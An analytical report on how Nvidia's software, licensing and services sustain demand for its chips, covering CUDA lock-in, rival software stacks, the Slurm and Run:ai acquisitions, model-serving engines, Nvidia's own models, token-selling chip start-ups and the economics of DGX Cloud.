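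CUDA locks in small customers more than the hyperscalers and AI labs that buy the most chips, because the cost of moving software is largely fixed while the savings grow with the number of chips. Suppose a lab needs 50 engineers for a year to move its software, at $1 million each, and then saves $6,000 on every chip. It recovers the cost after about 8,300 chips, and if it buys 100,000, it comes out $550 million ahead. A hospital that needs 64 chips would save only $384,000, enough to pay one of those engineers for less than five months.

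### What the licence forbids

Another way to leave Nvidia is to run existing CUDA programs on other chips without rewriting them. A translation layer intercepts a compiled program's requests to Nvidia's software and converts them, along with the program's kernels, into a form another chip can run. The best-known example is ZLUDA, which Andrzej Janik wrote first for Intel GPUs and then for AMD GPUs.

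The licence that developers accept when they download CUDA restricts moving programs to other companies' chips. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), for release 13.3 of the CUDA toolkit, prohibits reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling anything the toolkit produces in order to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". A separate clause permits developers to use the toolkit "to develop applications only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Both clauses read the same in NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2025). According to Tom's Hardware, the first clause is in the licence files for CUDA 11.6 and later, but not in those for 11.4 or 11.5. The site thought the clause's likely targets were ZLUDA and some Chinese chip makers.

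The ban on translation covers the toolkit's output, not the source code that programmers write. A company can still convert its own CUDA source to HIP, or compile it for AMD chips with a tool such as Spectral Compute's SCALE. The ban most affects customers who have only the compiled version of someone else's program. Courts do not appear to have ruled on the clause, and Nvidia may never need a ruling, because doubt alone can discourage a cautious company. AMD paid for Janik's work for two years and then stopped. Janik published the code in early 2024, but AMD's lawyers had him withdraw it that summer, and he started again with another backer. Another term lets Nvidia end the licence of anyone who takes part in a legal proceeding against it over the toolkit, which a company that depends on CUDA would have to consider before challenging these restrictions.

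### How far the alternatives have come

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA and includes HIP, the matrix libraries and the compilers. Ordinary PyTorch code has run on it without changes for years. In 2023 the start-up MosaicML trained language models on AMD's MI250 with PyTorch 2.0 and ROCm 5.4 without changing its own code. Each MI250 ran at about 80% of the speed of the 40 GB version of Nvidia's A100.

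In December 2024, SemiAnalysis tested matrix multiplication using the shapes that occur in training a large language model. AMD's MI300X is advertised at 1,307 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit format, and Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion. SemiAnalysis measured about 620 trillion on the MI300X and 720 trillion on the H100. The AMD result came from a special software build that an AMD engineer had prepared, and the public release was slower. One reason was that AMD's library often picked the wrong kernel for the shape of the matrices. Users could correct this by having the software try the alternatives, which took an hour or more for each model.

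AMD has bought several companies for their software engineers. In 2023 it bought Nod.ai, a compiler company, and in 2024 it paid $665 million for Silo AI, a Finnish lab that had trained language models on AMD chips. In 2025 it added Brium, another compiler company, and MK1, which makes software for running models. AMD's software seems to be improving as a result. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis compared AMD's newer MI355X with Nvidia's B200 at running the DeepSeek R1 model. The AMD chip kept up when the software used one or two of the main methods for saving time, but fell well behind when the software combined all of them, as the largest services do. These results go out of date quickly because AMD now releases new software every few weeks.

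Huawei's equivalent is CANN, which connects to PyTorch through a plug-in. Huawei said in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, which should help outside programmers find and fix its faults. That same month the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site to help. According to the newspaper, the attempt delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while still using Ascend chips to run it. Training is harder than running a finished model because thousands of chips must work together for weeks and a small numerical error can spoil the result.

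Google's XLA is a compiler that works on a whole model at once, rather than a library that handles one operation at a time. This suits Google's TPUs and JAX, the framework its own researchers favour, but has been awkward for PyTorch users. PyTorch normally runs each line of code as it reaches it. The older link between the two, PyTorch/XLA, instead collected operations and compiled them in batches, so a change in input length could cause a long pause while XLA recompiled. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta on a better connection, called TorchTPU. Google's engineers have since described a version that can run operations one by one, as PyTorch users expect. TPUs matter more to Nvidia now that Google also sells them to other companies.

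The Triton language, which OpenAI released in 2021, comes closest to letting programmers write a kernel once for several vendors' chips. A programmer describes what to do with each tile of data, and the compiler works out how to divide the work among the chip's threads. OpenAI showed that a matrix multiplication written in fewer than 25 lines of Triton could match the performance of cuBLAS. PyTorch's compiler now generates Triton code for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. But the best tile sizes differ between the two, and because Triton hides a chip's details, the chip's newest features are harder to use. In 2025 Triton's developers added a lower-level language, Gluon, which gives programmers control over those details but makes their code less portable. That December, Nvidia added tile-based programming to CUDA, so programmers can now write kernels in a style like Triton's without leaving Nvidia's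 tools.

AI may do more to weaken the lock-in than any of these projects. Writing kernels suits AI models well, because a computer can check the answer against a slower reference program and time the result. In early 2025 the best models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks in a test called KernelBench. A few months later Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. By January 2026 Anthropic had to replace a hiring test in which applicants optimised code for a simulated chip, because its Claude Opus 4.5 model did as well as the strongest applicants in the time allowed. The model had no library of tuned code for that chip to copy. The same month a programmer reported that Claude had moved one program's entire CUDA component to ROCm in about half an hour.

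If AI can write good kernels for any chip, Nvidia's twenty years of tuned code is worth much less. But Nvidia's engineers can use the same models and may well stay ahead on speed. AI also speeds up writing kernels more than testing them. A company that serves millions of people still has to run a new kernel at full scale before trusting it, which requires a lot of the new chips.

### The layer that shares out the cluster

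A cluster of thousands of chips also needs a scheduler, a program that decides whose job runs where and when. A researcher might ask for 64 servers with eight GPUs each for two days. The scheduler puts the request in a queue, finds servers that sit close together on the network, starts the program on all of them and frees them at the end. It can also run a short job on idle servers while a large job waits for enough of them to become free.

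A scheduler could send the same request to servers from any vendor, so it doesn't tie a program to a chip the way a kernel does. But it has to recognise each kind of GPU, account for how the network connects them, and set them up correctly for every job. If it does this badly for one vendor's chips, customers will find those chips harder to use, however good they are. Nvidia has bought two companies that make scheduling software.

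**Run:ai**, an Israeli start-up, made software for sharing GPUs among teams. A team with eight GPUs will often leave some idle. Run:ai puts everyone's GPUs in one pool, guarantees each team a share, lends out whatever is free, and can divide a single GPU among several small jobs. It runs on Kubernetes, the open-source system that most cloud companies use to manage programs on many servers. Nvidia announced the purchase in April 2024 and completed it on 30 December, according to Capacity's *Nvidia closes Run:ai deal* (2025).

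Run:ai's software helps customers get more work out of each GPU, so they may buy fewer. Some officials reviewing Nvidia's merger with Run:ai reportedly feared for this reason that Nvidia wanted to suppress the software, but Nvidia promised to make it open source. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted Run:ai's founders as saying that the software supported only Nvidia GPUs at the time, but that opening the code would let it reach "the entire AI ecosystem". The site took this as a hint that the software would later support rival chips.

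Nvidia has kept the promise to open the code, though slowly. It first released the scheduling component under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while still shipping it as part of the full Run:ai product. The whole platform followed on 13 October 2026, more than 21 months after the deal closed. Nvidia charges nothing for it and lets others build products on it, although anyone who wants the packaged version from Nvidia's catalogue must also accept the company's own licence terms (NVIDIA, 2026).

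Support for other chips is less certain. Nvidia presents Run:ai as part of DSX, its range of designs and software for AI data centres, and the component that divides up GPUs relies on CUDA. A company that wanted the same feature on AMD chips would have to write a substitute. Some of Nvidia's partners may have a reason to do so. Spectro Cloud, one of eight partners building Run:ai into their products, also tunes models for AMD servers, as described in its *Running Beam and Inkling open-weight models on your GPUs*. In November Nvidia expanded its software at this layer with two open-source projects for running Kubernetes services on GPUs, listed in its *Recent posts*.

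**SchedMD.** The second purchase worried more people, because rivals already depended on the product. Slurm is an open-source scheduler that began at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and its developers founded SchedMD in 2010 to sell support for it. Nvidia bought the company in December 2025 for an undisclosed price. SchedMD had several hundred customers, including government agencies and banks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). Slurm runs on about 60% of the world's supercomputers, Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026, and Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some of their AI work. AMD's *Release Notes* (2026) for its own MI325X and MI355X clusters also instruct users to submit jobs through Slurm, using a plug-in that Nvidia wrote.

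### Has Slurm stayed neutral?

When it announced the SchedMD deal, Nvidia promised to keep developing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software". Five people who use or build such systems told Cherney and Nellis they feared that Nvidia might still favour its own chips in subtler ways, such as by releasing updates for them first. Some cited Bright Computing, a maker of cluster-management software that Nvidia bought in 2022, saying its product still works with other chips but runs worse on them unless users do extra work. Nvidia rejected this and said the software supports nearly any cluster. In CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator*, one Nvidia reseller said the SchedMD deal made sense, while another was concerned because of an earlier Nvidia acquisition.

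Senator Elizabeth Warren raised similar fears in an April letter to the US secretaries of energy and defence (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Slurm remains free under the GPL, as The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* notes, and that licence lets anyone copy the existing code and develop it independently. Warren was therefore wrong to write that the purchase turns free software into a proprietary Nvidia product.

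Warren's point about support is stronger. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, expected to buy Slurm support directly from SchedMD for a planned supercomputer. An Air Force intelligence squadron concluded in 2020 that only SchedMD could supply the support it needed. The right to copy the code helps such customers less when the people who know it best work for Nvidia. They can choose other schedulers, such as Flux, which Livermore uses on its AMD-based supercomputer, El Capitan.

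Slurm's published code offers a partial test of these fears. Slurm already supported Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs before the purchase, as a list of optional libraries in SchedMD's *Slurm SC23 BOF* shows. The first big release under Nvidia's ownership was version 26.05, and most of its headline features are not specific to any vendor. Wickberg's *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* lists among them a way for running jobs to give back memory they no longer need and a faster way to schedule jobs that fit on one server.

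Some of the other work helps Nvidia's competitors. Slurm's *Changes in 26.05.0rc1* lists improvements for Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network that competes with Nvidia's, and support for three-dimensional torus networks, which Google uses for TPUs. Slurm can also now try each GPU plug-in in turn until it finds one that fits the machine. A maintenance update in March fixed the plug-in for Amazon's AI chips and one for Nvidia's rack-scale systems, according to SchedMD's *Slurm Versions 25.11.4 and 25.05.7 are now available* (2026). In November, NVIDIA's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) explained how to schedule quantum processors, which Nvidia doesn't make, but it sells equipment to connect them to its GPUs.

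However, Nvidia's own products have received more attention. Three changelog entries list fixes to how Slurm sets the clock speed of Nvidia GPUs, while that release seems to include no similar fixes for AMD or Intel GPUs. A companion project that connects Slurm to Kubernetes also gained trial support for NVLink, the network inside Nvidia's racks.

This imbalance is weak evidence of favouritism, because an independent SchedMD would probably have done much the same. Most of its customers own Nvidia GPUs, and the plug-in for Nvidia's racks is older than the purchase. A competitor's code can also be removed for innocent reasons. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11*, from the month before the sale, record the removal of a plug-in for an Intel processor that Intel had stopped making years earlier. Some users would surely have suspected favouritism if Nvidia had removed it a few weeks later.

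A better test, which an engineer suggested to Cherney and Nellis, is to compare how quickly Nvidia adds Slurm support for AMD's next chips, then due in late 2026, with how quickly it adds support for its own networking products. Version 26.05 came out too early for this comparison. AMD could write the support itself, since outsiders can submit code, but Nvidia's staff decide what to accept. Jacobsen (2026), in *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, calls Slurm "vendor-agnostic" and says the team plans major projects with "key customers". Users can't see which requests Nvidia has put off, even though they can see all the code it adds to Slurm.

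## Why do chip vendors run and package models?

A scheduler such as Slurm decides which servers a job gets. Once a company is serving a finished model to millions of people, the serving engine matters more than the scheduler, because it determines how many answers each chip can produce in an hour. A chip that produces more answers is worth more to its buyer, so vendors work hard on serving software that they mostly give away.

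### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on a single Nvidia H100 and has to summarise a 10,000-token contract. The engine first runs the whole contract through the model in one pass, which engineers call prefill. Every token is available from the start, so the chip can work on thousands of them at once. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion, so the contract needs 1.4 quadrillion. An H100 can do at most about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so prefill takes at least 0.7 seconds.

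In the next phase, called decode, the engine writes the summary one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. One token needs only 140 billion operations, which the H100 could do in 0.07 milliseconds. But the chip also has to fetch all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes a second. It can therefore write at most 48 tokens a second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

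Engines reduce this waste by serving many users together. In this example, arithmetic would take as long as fetching if there were about 300 users, but memory runs out long before that. To relate a new token to the earlier ones, the model needs two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, for each earlier token at each layer. Recalculating them for every new token would mean repeating prefill, so the engine stores them in a key-value cache. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, the cache normally takes about a third of a megabyte per token. The contract's cache takes 3.3 gigabytes, and an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has room for only three such caches beside the weights.

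Early engines wasted much of this scarce space. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues, who built the open-source engine vLLM at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that existing systems filled only 20% to 38% of their cache memory with real data, because they set aside room for the longest answer a user might get. vLLM allocates memory in small blocks as the answer grows. It handled two to four times as many requests as competing systems, including Nvidia's own FasterTransformer, at the same speed.

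### Splitting the work between chips

Prefill and decode slow each other down when they share a chip. While the H100 spends 0.7 seconds processing the lawyer's contract, its other users' answers stop mid-sentence. In that time, it could have generated more than 30 tokens for each of them. An engine can split the contract into pieces and process them between decode steps, but the lawyer then waits longer for the first word, and everyone else's answer still slows down.

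In *DistServe* (2024), Yinmin Zhong and colleagues measured how much capacity a GPU loses by handling both prefill and decode. They set limits on how long users should wait for the first token and for each later one, then tested a model with 13 billion weights on Nvidia's A100. A GPU doing both phases could handle 1.6 requests a second within the limits. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests a second together, or 3.3 each, about twice as many as a GPU that did both. The gain depends on the limits, so a company that processes documents overnight and can tolerate pauses has much less reason to split the phases.

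Splitting also creates work, because the prefill chip must send its cache to the decode chip. The contract's 3.3-gigabyte cache would take about 66 milliseconds to send over a fast network card, but about 7 over the NVLink connections inside an Nvidia server. Rafay's *NVIDIA Dynamo* (2026) adds that the operator must scale each group of chips separately and recover when one fails. A vendor that designs the network as well as the chips has an advantage in this work.

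Sometimes the service can skip most of prefill. If the lawyer asks a second question about the same contract, the server that still holds the contract's cache only has to process the new question. If the service chose randomly among 20 identical servers, it would pick that one 5% of the time. A cache-aware router tracks which server holds which text and weighs the prefill work saved against how busy that server is. *NVIDIA Dynamo*, an analysis of the program's source code, cites a result from Baseten, a model-hosting company, whose users got their first token twice as fast with this kind of routing.

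### What Nvidia gives away and what it charges for

Dynamo is Nvidia's free program for splitting the phases and routing requests, published under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to the project's page, *Dynamo*, it sits above the serving engines and does not replace them. It supports vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM. The first full version came out on 12 March 2026, and NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.0.0* (2026) lists 90 contributors to it.

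| Software | What it does | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM | Serving engine | Free | Nvidia |
| Dynamo | Coordinates engines on many servers | Free | Built for Nvidia, but others may adapt the code |
| NIM | Ready-made package of model, engine and settings | Free for development, AI Enterprise licence for production | Nvidia |
| AI Enterprise | Support, tested software and the right to use NIM in production | $4,500 per GPU per year (2025 list price) | Nvidia |
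| vLLM, SGLang | Independent serving engines | Free | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Huawei and others |

Nvidia's performance claims for Dynamo vary widely. In its launch announcement, reprinted in TechIntelPro's *NVIDIA Enters Production With Dynamo Inference OS for AI Factories* (2026), Nvidia credits the software with up to seven times the performance on Blackwell GPUs. The source-code analysis lists a 750-fold gain on one of Nvidia's newest racks, most of which must come from the hardware or a weak baseline. The results of a narrower Nvidia test are easier to believe. When users sent images to a Qwen model, storing the processed images cut the wait for the first token by up to 30% and raised output by up to 25%.

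NIM, which Nvidia introduced in March 2024, is for customers who don't want to make these choices themselves. A NIM container is a software package that holds a model, an engine and settings that suit the customer's GPU. Customers can start it with one command, and programs written for OpenAI's service can use it with few changes. Developers can try NIM for free, but a company that uses it in production needs the AI Enterprise licence. Cloud customers can instead pay about $1 per GPU per hour, or about $8,760 a year for a GPU that runs continuously.

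A large AI company won't pay that when its engineers can run vLLM for free. With 10,000 GPUs, it would owe $45 million a year. The licence suits hospitals, banks and government offices that have few GPUs and want someone to call when the software breaks. It also contributes little to Nvidia's revenue. In August 2024 Kress expected software and support to bring in about $2 billion a year by the end of that fiscal year, equal to 1.5% of the year's total revenue of $130.5 billion. Nvidia's serving software benefits the company mainly by making its chips more attractive.

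Nvidia has bought several companies that specialised in making models cheaper to run, including Deci and OctoAI in 2024 and CentML in 2025. OctoAI's customers had the most to lose, because the company hosted models and charged for their use. It closed this service on 31 October 2024, within weeks of the sale. OctoAI's founders had also created TVM, an open-source compiler that prepares models for many vendors' chips. TVM remains free, but some of its leading engineers now work for Nvidia, which has little to gain from making chips interchangeable.

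### The independent engines

vLLM and SGLang began as university projects, and each now has a company behind it. vLLM's founders raised $150 million for theirs, Inferact, in January 2026, and SGLang's set up RadixArk at about the same time. SGLang became popular partly because it stores text that several requests share only once, which helps when every request to an application starts with the same long instructions.

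Nvidia's engineers contribute to vLLM and SGLang, even though both engines also make AMD's chips easier to use. Nvidia has little choice, since many customers have settled on one of the two and will judge its GPUs by how well they run it. Dynamo's documentation, *dynamo-llm 1.0.0*, recommends TensorRT-LLM for maximum performance, SGLang for high-volume serving and vLLM for the widest choice of features.

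In a 2025 test by Clarifai, a company that hosts models, the fastest engine depended on how many requests ran at once. Clarifai ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on two H100s. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM was fastest with a single request, and SGLang was fastest with 50. With 100 requests, vLLM led with about 4,700 tokens a second, against 3,200 for SGLang and 1,900 for TensorRT-LLM. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens at those speeds would cost 24 cents with vLLM, 35 cents with SGLang and 58 cents with TensorRT-LLM. A skilled engineer could probably have improved any of these results, and all three engines have changed a great deal since then. SemiAnalysis now repeats its own tests every night because the software keeps changing. Still, a gap this large could wipe out the profit of a company that sells tokens, and the test shows that Nvidia's engine isn't always the best choice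 on Nvidia's own chips.

Since customers can replace the engine so easily, Nvidia has more to gain from Dynamo, the coordinating layer above it. Dynamo also has an open-source competitor, llm-d, which Red Hat launched in 2025 with Google, IBM, CoreWeave and Nvidia itself. llm-d does much the same job, uses vLLM as its engine and supports several vendors' chips.

### Why Nvidia trains models of its own

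Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a company filing described in The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. That is $5.2 billion a year, or about four days of revenue at the current rate. If Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of extra chip sales, the models need to add only $7 billion a year in chip sales to cover their cost, around 1.5% of the company's present sales. Nobody outside the company can measure whether they do.

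In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia gives "market development" as its reason for releasing models faster. The economics of complements explains part of this, but Nvidia has other motives. The Decoder saw Nvidia's spending on models partly as a response to the popularity of Chinese open models. Developers who build on a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba depend on a lab that may one day optimize its models for Huawei's chips first. Training models also gives Nvidia's engineers a large in-house user. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in a 4-bit number format that Blackwell GPUs handle in hardware, which showed other labs that the format works.

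Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026, has about 120 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for each token, so it runs fast for its size. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 85.6% on PinchBench, a test of how well a model directs an AI agent. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, roughly eight times as large, scored 84.8%, and a Qwen model about the size of Nemotron scored 84.5%. These differences are small and may not mean much, but a model that matches a far larger one is useful to a company that pays for the computing.

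New models have followed every few months. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) announced Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which also handles images, and a companion model, Bolt. On 1 December Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Decision, for quick choices within an agent's work, and said that Nemotron 4 Super would arrive in early 2027. The Nemotron Coalition, a group of partner companies that recently added cybersecurity firms, provides some of the data and expertise for the next family.

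Nvidia intends Nemotron 4 for "coding and enterprise knowledge work", uses for which OpenAI and Anthropic also sell models to businesses. Some evidence suggests that a customer has already chosen Nemotron over a leading paid model. Lila Sciences, a biotechnology company, trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL further on recipes for quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) reports that the resulting model was 61% accurate and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at much lower cost. The article calls Nvidia's free dataset a loss leader for its hardware.

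This was one narrow task, which Nvidia chose for its own press release. Most published comparisons set Nemotron against other open models, so it may mainly take users from Qwen and Kimi. The labs are more likely to lose simple, repetitive work, such as sorting documents, where a small model with some extra training is good enough and a company can run it around the clock. They can respond with cheaper models of their own. The shift poses little risk to Nvidia for now, because a task that moves from Claude to Nemotron will usually still run on GPUs, and Nvidia gains a sale if the paid model was running on a TPU or Trainium chip.

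### Start-ups that sell tokens

Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova began by selling machines. Their chips differ, but each company found that its own could generate answers faster than a GPU. Cerebras and Groq keep a model's weights in SRAM, memory on the processor itself, so the chip spends little time loading them. Cerebras's current wafer-sized chip can read its SRAM at 21 petabytes a second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory.

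But SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example would need more than 300 chips. By running a cloud, Groq could buy the racks itself, load a popular model and let thousands of customers share the cost.

Groq opened its cloud service in early 2024, and that April its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, told *EE Times* that the company no longer sold hardware. The service ran Llama 3 70B at around 300 tokens a second and charged 59 cents per million tokens read and 79 cents per million written. In August Cerebras launched a service that ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens a second for 60 cents per million tokens. Two weeks later SambaNova claimed 461 tokens a second on the same model and 132 on the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion weights. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Intel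 was in talks to buy SambaNova for about $1.6 billion, less than a third of its 2021 valuation. The talks ended without a sale, and Intel and other investors put new money into the company instead.

Cerebras has changed its business the most. According to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026), it sold only hardware in 2023. The table combines annual revenue from Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026) with quarterly results from GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

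| Period | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $212.0 million | $78.3 million | 27% |
| 2025 | $358.4 million | $151.6 million | 30% |
| January–March 2026 | $110.6 million | $82.8 million | 43% |
| July–September 2026 | $68.9 million | $141.9 million | 67% |

Cerebras gives up much less profit than Nvidia would by keeping its machines to run a cloud service instead of selling them. In the first quarter of 2026, its gross margin was 49% on cloud services and 41% on hardware, according to The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Reports Q1 2026 Revenue of $193.4 Million* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin on chip sales is far higher. Cerebras's management warned that its cloud margin would fall for a time because the company has been renting space and equipment while it builds its own data centres (MarketBeat, 2026).

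Much of Cerebras's expected growth comes from one customer, OpenAI. In January, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras through 2028 for about $10 billion, according to Cyborg's *Cerebras Systems Inc* (2026). By spring the two companies had raised the deal's value above $20 billion, more than 20 times what Cerebras expects to earn in 2026. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion. Cerebras had only recently stopped depending on G42, and it now depends on OpenAI's continued demand for fast token generation. Investors evidently trust that this demand will last, since Cerebras raised $6.4 billion in its stock market listing in May.

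Larger cloud providers have also become interested. Cerebras (2026) expects its technology to reach Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, in early 2027, with prefill and decode on separate machines, a split it says raises output fivefold. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reports in *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026) that Oracle will add the technology to its own cloud next year. EconoTimes reports in *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) that revenue from a deal with Microsoft could start in the first quarter. After proving its chips through its own token service, Cerebras can now reach users through clouds with far more customers.

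### What Nvidia got from Groq

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia would license its technology and hire Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other employees. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reported that Groq would remain independent and keep running GroqCloud. One of Groq's investors told CNBC that the deal was worth $20 billion, almost three times Groq's latest valuation.

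Nvidia's accounts show a lower figure. The company paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer can't assign to any particular asset. By that accounting, about 85% of the money went on the team and its potential future work. Nvidia took no shares, existing products or customer contracts, according to longform.social. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) called this structure a "reverse acquihire" and noted that such deals avoid the antitrust scrutiny that acquisitions often attract.

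The deal produced a product in under three months. In March Nvidia showed the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of Groq's language processing units (LPUs) that works alongside Nvidia's GPU racks, and in August it announced full production. Nvidia still buys the LPUs from Groq while it develops its own, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026). Nvidia had also planned the Rubin CPX, a specialised chip for long prompts, but by the spring its representatives would talk only about LPUs when ServeTheHome and other reporters asked about the CPX.

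The GPUs process the prompt during prefill, and the two racks share the work of decode. In decode, the GPUs handle attention, the step that relates each new token to all the earlier ones and needs the large cache. The LPUs do most of the remaining arithmetic. An LPX rack has 256 LPUs with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM, which they can read at 40 petabytes a second. That is about 25 times as fast as the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack can read their memory, but the GPUs have about 160 times as much memory.

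LPUs make Nvidia's fastest service up to five times as fast for each user, but ServeTheHome notes that total output for the same electricity falls as the LPUs do more of the work. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, an LPX system generated 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia said this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome took to be Cerebras's machine. Using a small model favors the LPX, since 31 billion weights fit easily into one rack. A model with 2 trillion weights, at a byte each, would fill the SRAM of about 16 racks.

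Nvidia's sales pitch depends on people paying a lot for fast answers. Nvidia claims on its product page that the LPX can bring in ten times as much revenue per watt, but this figure assumes that the fastest tokens will sell for $150 per million and the next fastest for $45, compared with $6 for a slower grade. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras suggests that some buyers value speed highly. Programmers waiting for an AI agent to finish dozens of steps may well pay extra, but there seems little reason to pay more to have a contract summarised in one second instead of five.

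### The companies in between

Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten host open models and sell access to them, mostly on Nvidia GPUs that they buy or rent. Nvidia has invested in all three, and in February it named them and DeepInfra as providers that use Blackwell (Nvidia, 2026). Their profit is the difference between what they charge for tokens and what they pay for the chips, and Nvidia affects both amounts.

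Dynamo helps hosting companies such as Fireworks, but it also helps their competitors. Splitting prefill from decode used to require a team of specialists, which was a good reason to pay Fireworks instead of hiring one. Now a newcomer can download most of the software. NIM competes with hosting companies more directly, because a bank that can start a well-tuned model with one command has less need for them. Nvidia also lets developers call models through its own website, although mainly as a trial. Nebius is adding the LPX to Token Factory, a service that sells tokens in competition with these hosting companies.

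The hosting companies still have some protection. Together's chief scientist is Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, and a company with people like that can stay ahead of free software for some time. Many customers also want another company to be responsible for keeping the service running at all hours, which they don't get with a container alone. The hosting companies can also buy chips from AMD, and since vLLM and SGLang run on those chips, they could move popular models over more easily than most of Nvidia's customers could. None of this protects their prices, because every host of open models sells nearly the same product, and Groq and Cerebras have shown that a chip maker can offer it without paying another company's margin on the chips.

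Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia influence over where hosting services such as Together, Fireworks, Groq and Cerebras find customers, because developers who pick a model on the site can send requests to it through any of them. Huang promised that developers would remain free to choose among clouds and inference providers, but the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Huang's promise doesn't cover which provider the site suggests first, and many developers will never change that setting.

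## What happened when chip vendors ran their own clouds?

Nvidia's attempt to sell computing under its own name lasted less than three years. In 2022 it asked Amazon and other big cloud companies to let it lease Nvidia-powered servers in their data centres, which it would rent out to AI developers. The Information reported in 2023 that some of those developers were among the cloud companies' biggest customers. Nvidia's bargaining position improved during the talks because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the cloud companies soon ran short of Nvidia's chips, and they all needed the H100, which Nvidia was about to release.

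NVIDIA (2023) announced its DGX Cloud service on 21 March 2023 for companies that wanted an AI supercomputer without buying, housing and running one. Prices started at $36,999 a month for one instance, a server with eight A100 or H100 GPUs, according to the trade publication DCD. That works out at about $6.34 per GPU per hour. In *NVIDIA DGX Cloud AI Supercomputing Brings AI Training as-a-Service*, Crouse (2023) put the price of Nvidia's own DGX server at $200,000, or less than six months' rent. The service opened to all customers in July, on machines in Oracle's cloud.

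AIwire (2023) calculated that DGX Cloud cost about twice as much as a Microsoft Azure instance with eight A100s. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Azure machine had half as much GPU memory and its price didn't include software or engineering help from Nvidia. Some large companies signed up anyway. Futuriom's *NVIDIA Takes AI Supercomputer to the Cloud* (2023) named Amgen, a biotechnology company that used the service for drug discovery, and CCC, which makes software for insurers.

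### Renting back its own chips

Nvidia offered DGX Cloud without building data centres for it. A cloud company bought and ran Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia leased them back and rented them to its own customers at prices it set.

Suppose a cloud company buys a server from Nvidia for $300,000 and spends another $150,000 over four years on electricity, space and staff. Nvidia leases the server back for $12,000 a month on a four-year contract. The cloud company collects $576,000 and makes a profit of $126,000, even if nobody uses the machine. Nvidia also spends $2,000 a month on software and support, so it needs $14,000 a month from customers to break even. If it charges them $20,000 a month, it has to keep the server rented 70% of the time.

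| Outcome over four years | Cloud company's profit | Nvidia's profit on renting | Nvidia's profit including the server sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rented, at $20,000 a month | $126,000 | $288,000 | $513,000 |
| Rented half the time, at $20,000 | $126,000 | −$192,000 | $33,000 |
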